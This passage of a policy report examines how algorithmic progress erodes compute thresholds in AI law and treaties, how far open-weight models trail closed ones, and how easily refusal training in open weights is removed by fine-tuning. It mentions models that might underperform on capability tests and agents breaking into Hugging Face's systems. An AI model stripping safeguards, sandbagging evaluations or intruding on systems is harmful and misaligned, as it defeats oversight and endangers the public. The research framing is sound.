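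The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*, and they call the rise in performance at a given level of spending the *performance effect*. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware also contributes to the falling cost, since the computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Combined with a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, this would make a given capability about 4.2 times cheaper each year.

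Both effects weaken a threshold expressed in FLOP. The access effect lets more developers reach a capability that already takes less compute than the threshold, and none of them has to notify anyone. The performance effect improves the models trained just below the threshold. A company that trains a new model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP every year never crosses a 10^25 threshold, even though each model is better than the last.

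The largest investors also gain from better algorithms, and they have historically increased their spending faster than everyone else. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of a few rich developers and to spread later. The delay gives governments some time to prepare. The leaders might also use their stronger models for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. A treaty that stops all training above some level would also stop the leaders from building those stronger models, so it would provide less of this protection than a reporting law.

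### Reasons to lower a threshold and reasons to raise it

A regulator that wanted only to keep covering the same capabilities would lower the threshold at the rate of algorithmic progress. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why this is difficult. The same progress also puts more capable models within reach of start-ups and university groups. A lower threshold would bring many of them under rules meant for the largest companies, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. Algorithmic progress can therefore also be a reason to raise the threshold.

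Other developments can justify raising the threshold. Regulators impose duties on large models partly because the risks are uncertain, and experience may show that models of a certain size are fairly harmless. Society can also adapt, so that a once-dangerous capability does less damage a few years later. For this reason, Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. Cheaper hardware lets more developers cross the threshold but doesn't change how risky any model above it is, so a government that raises the threshold to reduce its workload accepts more risk.

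*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds, which indicates how much work such a threshold could create. Kumar and Manning projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. About 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the count rises from 2 to a median of 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. The forecast adds more models each year than the year before.

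The same method's intervals contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their database also leaves out many lesser-known models, which biases the medians downward. But some models in the count would fall outside European law because their developers release only in other countries.

A fixed threshold can therefore miss small models that have become capable while covering a growing number of large models, many of them well behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

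A threshold that follows the largest training runs moves up over time, while one that follows a fixed capability moves down as algorithms improve. The compute of the largest runs has grown about 4-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a frontier-based threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would stand at 6.4 × 10^26. Even with 3-fold algorithmic progress a year, a threshold that followed a fixed capability would fall to 3.7 × 10^23, about 1,700 times lower. A single number therefore can't keep the workload steady and also keep covering the same capabilities.

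### Thresholds in law

The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

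This second route lets the Commission act on a capable model even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and the duty to notify the Commission depends mainly on the compute figure.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. It does so through *delegated acts*, which don't require a new law. The article doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Algorithmic improvement is a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target that would raise the threshold as the frontier advances. They also think the mention of hardware may rest on a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips don't change what a given amount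 of training compute can produce.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. The paper describes the threshold, still 10^25 in April 2026, as static, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the amendments were meant to simplify the rules and reduce overlaps with other laws, and they postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

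The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 32 months after EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. It can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would have taken about 5 × 10^23 when enforcement began.

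The American thresholds are higher. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A state department must review the definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

Both follow a figure from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23. It required the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, and Heim and Koessler thought a check every couple of months would be about right. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported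 a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the thresholds had eroded much.

All of these rules depend on compute figures that developers report themselves. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical method for checking those figures. An update clause therefore helps only if the regulator has trustworthy data on how much compute developers used to train recent models.

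### A treaty that bans large training runs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement with much lower thresholds and much stronger consequences. States would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

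The ban would apply to models that are ordinary today. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't consider current frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit below them because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because it expected the agreement to take effect only one or two years later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. That could happen while the agreement is still being negotiated.

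Other treaty proposals set quite different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and colleagues and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, which equals about eight years of algorithmic progress at the 3-fold rate, or a little over three years at the 16-fold rate.

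Scher and colleagues don't think a low threshold is enough, so their agreement also restricts research. They give three reasons. The first is that steady progress would each year shrink the cluster needed to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. If it fell by a factor of 16, that would take one year. After that, governments would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. The second reason is the risk of sudden jumps such as the Transformer. The third is that a method other than deep learning, today's approach based on large neural networks, might need far less compute from the start.

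By this formula, if such restrictions cut yearly progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a tenfold margin would last 5.7 years instead of 2.1. At 1.1-fold it would last 24 years. Under this treaty, how long the threshold remains effective depends more on the research ban than on the exact number of FLOP.

Enforcing the research ban would be difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would check that developers use only methods from an approved list in monitored training runs, so a new algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States may also keep inspectors out of classified programmes. If AI systems learn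 to do the research, tracking human researchers will be much less effective.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, and that a government could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. But they argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is close, or that it would be so dangerous, has much less reason to accept the restrictions and monitoring.

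### What training compute leaves out

Developers and users can get better results from a finished model by spending more compute on each answer, which is called *inference scaling*. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many attempts from which a program picks the best. A training-compute threshold does not count this compute.

If the extra compute at inference is worth a factor of s in training compute, a margin of m shrinks to m/s. The move to reasoning models was worth about a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute, according to an estimate in the previous section, and a gain of that size would use up a tenfold margin at once. Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that improvements after pre-training would remain limited, and that a small model would not overtake models trained with hundreds of times more compute. Large models may also gain more from such methods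 than small ones do, so models would still rank partly by training compute even as they all improve.

Barnett notes that if a dangerous result takes an enormous amount of inference, only someone with a large cluster can produce it, and such clusters would already be monitored under a strict treaty. But the treaty allows ordinary inference, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips are used for, or confirm that they run only approved models, which is more intrusive than checking that nobody is training. Regulators enforcing a law like the AI Act, which doesn't track chips at all, know even less about how much inference people use.

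Not everyone agrees on what counts as training, either. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, with 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that other companies often fine-tune a model again after its release. Counting only pre-training was a reasonable simplification in 2024, but it becomes less reasonable as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives rewards for success.

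Distributed training mainly makes an illegal run harder to detect. Barnett writes that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. He adds that a competent adversary might evade the internet providers' checks. Large AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on distributed training.

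### Whether a cap slows its own erosion

Researchers need compute to invent better algorithms, so a cap on compute might slow the progress that undermines it. If this effect were strong, the times in the table would be too short. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests the idea on 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, Barnett used the original publication to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps.

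A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. But the two caps don't affect all the same innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and a short test was enough to confirm they worked. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but about as much hardware as 50 H100s.

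The Transformer is the clearest example of algorithmic progress that a compute cap would not prevent by itself. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the algorithmic gain up to 2023 to this design. According to Barnett's figures, the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, those experiments would be far too small to need approval, and only the treaty's research restrictions would apply to them.

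Barnett counted the innovations without measuring how much each contributed, so half of them may not account for half of the progress. If a cap did remove half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, a 3-fold yearly rate would fall to about 1.7-fold, and every time in the table would double. A tenfold margin would then last 4.2 years, which would be a real gain but still far too short for a treaty that is supposed to last for decades.

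The study could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work showing that an idea still helped in large models, so finding an innovation took more compute than the study counts. But researchers under a cap would use compute more carefully, running smaller tests and stopping unpromising ones earlier. Barnett thinks that, on balance, his method overstates what a cap would do. The study covers only methods used in two families of open models, and leaves out post-training and whatever closed laboratories have kept secret.

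The compute used to develop new innovations has been growing, which could make caps more effective later. Excluding the nine innovations with negligible compute, the experiments took 2.5 times as many operations each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress. It isn't clear that future ideas will need that much compute. He also found that researchers with more hardware used more operations, so some of the growth may reflect what they had available.

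As the previous section noted, improvements that help only at large scale do little to undermine a cap. The greater danger comes from improvements that take little compute and work at every scale, and from a new design that someone has tested on a small machine and that later proves important.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is crude and that its relation to risk weakens as algorithms improve, but argue that a threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny. In their scheme, once a model crosses the threshold, the developer notifies the regulator and tests the model, and the results determine which protections it needs. Precautions that turn out to be unnecessary can end.

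Regulators in other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates in detail only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform's user count is weak evidence of what happens on it.

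As a threshold, training compute has advantages that better measures of risk lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can help to verify it. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they are possible only during or after training. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and a developer might deliberately make its model underperform, or the model might do so itself. *Effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, would deal with erosion directly. But researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use for the adjustment, and an outsider would need confidential information to check a developer's figure.

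The defence is convincing for a law that mainly requires information. A developer whose harmless model is covered by the filter has to do some unnecessary testing, and if the filter misses a dangerous model, other rules may still apply and the Commission can at least classify that model individually. A treaty that relies on its threshold to keep dangerous models from existing has no such fallback, because a single mistake may produce a model that nobody can reliably delete. This is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers a threshold far below the current frontier, even though that would mean giving up a good deal of harmless and useful AI.

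A compute threshold used as a first filter also works best for new capabilities, because the largest developers usually reach them first, in models far above any likely threshold. A government can then learn about a dangerous capability while only a few companies have it. Pilz and colleagues propose using that period to share information with those companies and prepare defences before others can train similar models. The period may be much shorter than the rate of algorithmic progress implies if one of the companies publishes its model's weights.

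## What releasing model weights ends, and how far open models trail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access to the model or recall the copies. Keeping the weights secret restricts access to a dangerous ability only as long as no other developer publishes a model with the same ability. The *open-model lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most measurements from 2026 fall between three and seven months.

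### Controls that need the developer's servers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a developer permanently loses many of its ways to detect and stop misuse when it releases a model's weights. The table shows what happens to six common access limits.

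| Access limit | On the developer's servers | Once people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Separate programs check requests and answers and block harmful ones | Users run the model without the filters |
| Monitoring | Staff look for patterns of misuse across many conversations | The developer can't see what private users ask |
| Account bans | The developer closes the accounts of people who break its rules | Users need no account |
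| Tool permissions | The developer decides whether the model may browse the web or run code | Users connect whatever tools they like |
| Staged access | Selected organisations get the model first | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Withdrawal | The developer shuts the model down or replaces it with a safer version | Old copies keep working |

The developer can still filter requests on its own website, and cloud companies that host the model can add their own filters, but nobody can impose filters on every copy. If one host blocks a request, the user can go to another or run the model privately. Many open models have licences that restrict their use, but these are hard to enforce against someone using a private machine. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so copies include them, though AISI notes that users can often remove them easily.

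A developer that keeps its model's weights private can control who gets access and when. As Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work. The developer of an open model has to take its precautions before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

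### Leaks and thefts

Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and anyone with a copy could use the models without Meta's approval. In July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

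A leak or theft ends access limits just as a release does, but the chance of containing the model depends on how many people have the weights. Once thousands have downloaded it, there is little hope of stopping its spread. If only a small group has it, Barnett thinks the authorities might intervene, but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. A thief may also keep quiet, so the developer would continue to rely on access limits that the thief has already bypassed.

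Deleting the original doesn't solve this, because ordinary training produces many copies. Developers train large models on many chips at once and save intermediate versions along the way. An attacker might also recover the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. The developer can't simply be trusted either, since it could extract weights from its own secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

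### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026 it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Four months therefore looks short for this gap, partly because Epoch AI uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

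For each day in the period, the researchers took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and the published figure is the average over all days. To test for significance, they redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws, so it can count even when it is probably the weaker model. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

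The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. But the error ranges of their scores overlap widely, so the two models may count as equal under the lenient rule.

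The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. Anyone relying on the average may therefore have much less time than it suggests.

Even the six-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading closed companies also don't always release their most capable models, so the real frontier can be further ahead than the data show.

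yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index and got a similar result. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 at the time. A lag of 3.4 months tells us how old the closed models at GLM-5.2's level were, and leaves open how long it will take an open model to reach 60.

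General scores may hide differences in the abilities that governments worry about most. AISI measured the lag in hacking separately. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. The tasks range from ones suited to a technical person with little security experience to ones suited to an expert with ten years or more. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

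AISI also tested whether models could plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

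Other tests of hacking give similar figures. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks in which open models trailed leading models by about 5.7 months. Since 2024, the length of task that leading models can manage has doubled at about that interval, so open models could handle tasks roughly half as long as leading models could. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months.

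| Measurement | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| yaroslavvb, general capability | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
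| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, hacking | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag fell after 2025 while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, and their methods differ too much to combine the figures. Individual cases vary more than the averages. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

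How far open models lagged in the past is also a poor guide to what happens after a sudden advance. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured so far, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

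Open models can become more dangerous as they improve, even if they trail closed models by the same amount of time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

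### The hardware that an open model needs

Most people who can download a leading open model can't run it at home. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one terabyte of weights takes at least 13 chips, which would cost around $400,000 at 2025 prices. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could. Thirteen chips would also fall within the 16-chip limit for unmonitored hardware in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

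Renting is much cheaper. At developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are estimates, because AISI ran the open models on other hosts. A host can monitor requests, however, so a criminal may prefer to pay more for private hardware.

Smaller models eventually bring the same performance to ordinary computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Such cards typically have 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, a small fraction of what the largest open models need. If the finding still holds, a company with a server might get a capability four to seven months after it appears in the best closed models, and a hobbyist some months later. The finding is based on models from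 before the 2026 releases, however, and a small model that matches an older one on benchmarks may be less useful for long tasks.

After a model's weights are released, a government could still try to limit access to the hardware needed to run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. But Barnett thinks that for a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, which may be impossible.

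### Why open models stay close to the frontier

Open developers mostly train their own models, so they can catch up even if closed companies keep their weights secure. They benefit from published methods and from needing less compute over time to reach a known capability. In its table of models, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. The models' scores differ by less than two points. If the figures are right, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 within six months with less than a tenth of the compute.

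That is faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. Even at a 16-fold yearly rate, better methods take ten months to make up a tenfold difference in compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may do better on benchmarks than in practical use. Open developers may also be getting help from closed models.

Developers can copy part of a closed model's capability through distillation, which means sending the model a large number of requests and training their own model on its answers and any visible reasoning. They don't need access to the closed model's weights. Filters that look for dangerous requests may miss distillation, because requests for ordinary mathematics or code are useful training material.

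*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 report of industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. Anthropic responded by preventing users from altering a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, and by strengthening the isolation between its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such accusations, and it is unclear how much longer open models' lag would be without distillation. Staged access should work better than technical obstacles, since outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't query.

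Even if all distillation stopped, open developers could keep improving their models with reinforcement learning and other training of their own. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The two models were released about two months apart. Z.ai does not have to repeat the most expensive stage of training for every advance, which helps a company with fewer chips than its American rivals.

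The lag also depends on whether the companies that train good models publish their weights. American companies often keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5, and the open model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150.0. Meta published its Llama models but offered Muse Spark only through its own service in April 2026. The leading open models in the 2026 tests came from Chinese companies, so the lag could change considerably if a few of them changed what they publish.

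### The case for releasing weights

Publishing model weights can be good business for companies behind the frontier. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that Chinese developers gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained trust, users around the world and brand recognition. Customers gain from the competition, since they can compare prices, run a model themselves and adapt it to their own work.

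AISI lists several other benefits. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines, so no data goes to the provider. The provider can't change or withdraw a model that users depend on, so users also value the permanence that makes a release dangerous. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Supporters of open models also argue that the models help defend against attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Security teams that run their own copy of a model also don't risk having a provider's filters block legitimate requests about malicious code.

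Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't keep up with a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week. There is also evidence of misuse. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. That shows the hackers found the model useful, but not how much it added to what they could already do.

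Much of the case for release doesn't require the most dangerous models to be open. Researchers can study the weights of a moderately capable model, and a law firm can use one to sort documents privately. The defence argument is harder to meet this way, because a weak model may not help much against an attacker with a strong one. Closed companies can give strong models to selected defenders, as Anthropic did, but then the company decides who deserves protection. Papadatos says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which is a narrower position than a general ban on open weights.

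### Whether the releases will continue

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export licences for the weights of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need a licence if it met any one of three criteria: training with at least 10^26 FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or a place among the world's top ten in public evaluations. No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by then, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only four Chinese models had passed the size threshold, and developers could keep future models just below it. The top-ten criterion could cover many more models, because the draft mentions several kinds of ranking without specifying who compiles them.

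China's proposed export controls would not restrict models that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the controls also would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. A Chinese company could therefore keep its weights at home and still sell access to the model abroad.

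The public consultation closed on 15 November. A day later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and did not release the weights. This was not entirely new, since Epoch AI's table lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless presents it as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba also promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

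China's government has not clearly turned against open models. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for more openness in AI and for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the export proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

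The United States has not stopped the supply either. Zhou notes that by October 2026 it had not put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that the scheme does not yet cover open ones.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, open models would probably fall further behind on future capabilities. People would keep the models they have already downloaded, and could still fine-tune them or connect them to better tools. For now, some companies are instead trying to make their models less dangerous before release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson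 that removing hacking-related material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

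## How long safeguards built into open weights last

A *built-in safeguard* is a protection carried in a model's weights, so every copy includes it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer limit access to the model, and built-in safeguards are its only protection against misuse of the copies. But anyone who downloads the model can change its weights, which can remove the safeguards.

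Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add training meant to make the refusals hard to undo, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In published tests, researchers removed refusals easily, and most training against tampering only delayed their removal. Leaving out dangerous knowledge has worked best so far, though mainly in small models and against modest amounts of further training.

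### Why trained refusal is shallow

A language model learns most of what it knows during pre-training and learns to refuse later. Refusal training changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites a description of safety training as a "wrapper" around existing capabilities. Removing the effects of safety training takes far less data and compute than the original training because the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

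OpenAI confirmed this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its general ability (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with at most 8 billion weights. It tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, which change the model's weights or its internal signals while it runs. For each pairing of model and tampering method, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers.

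A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, a model that agreed to every request could appear dangerous even if tampering had left it too impaired to give useful help. All 21 models still reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Size did not protect the models either. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, while its 8-billion-weight relative reached 0.83 under the same kind of tampering.

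Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Two of the nine tests used such data, and the models in both became more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore weaken the safeguard without intending to.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals last. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of them. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can be designed to prevent either. *Anchoring* defences are meant to stop further training from making the model harmful, while *self-destruction* defences are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability.

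Several of these methods rehearse an attack before release. The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′),

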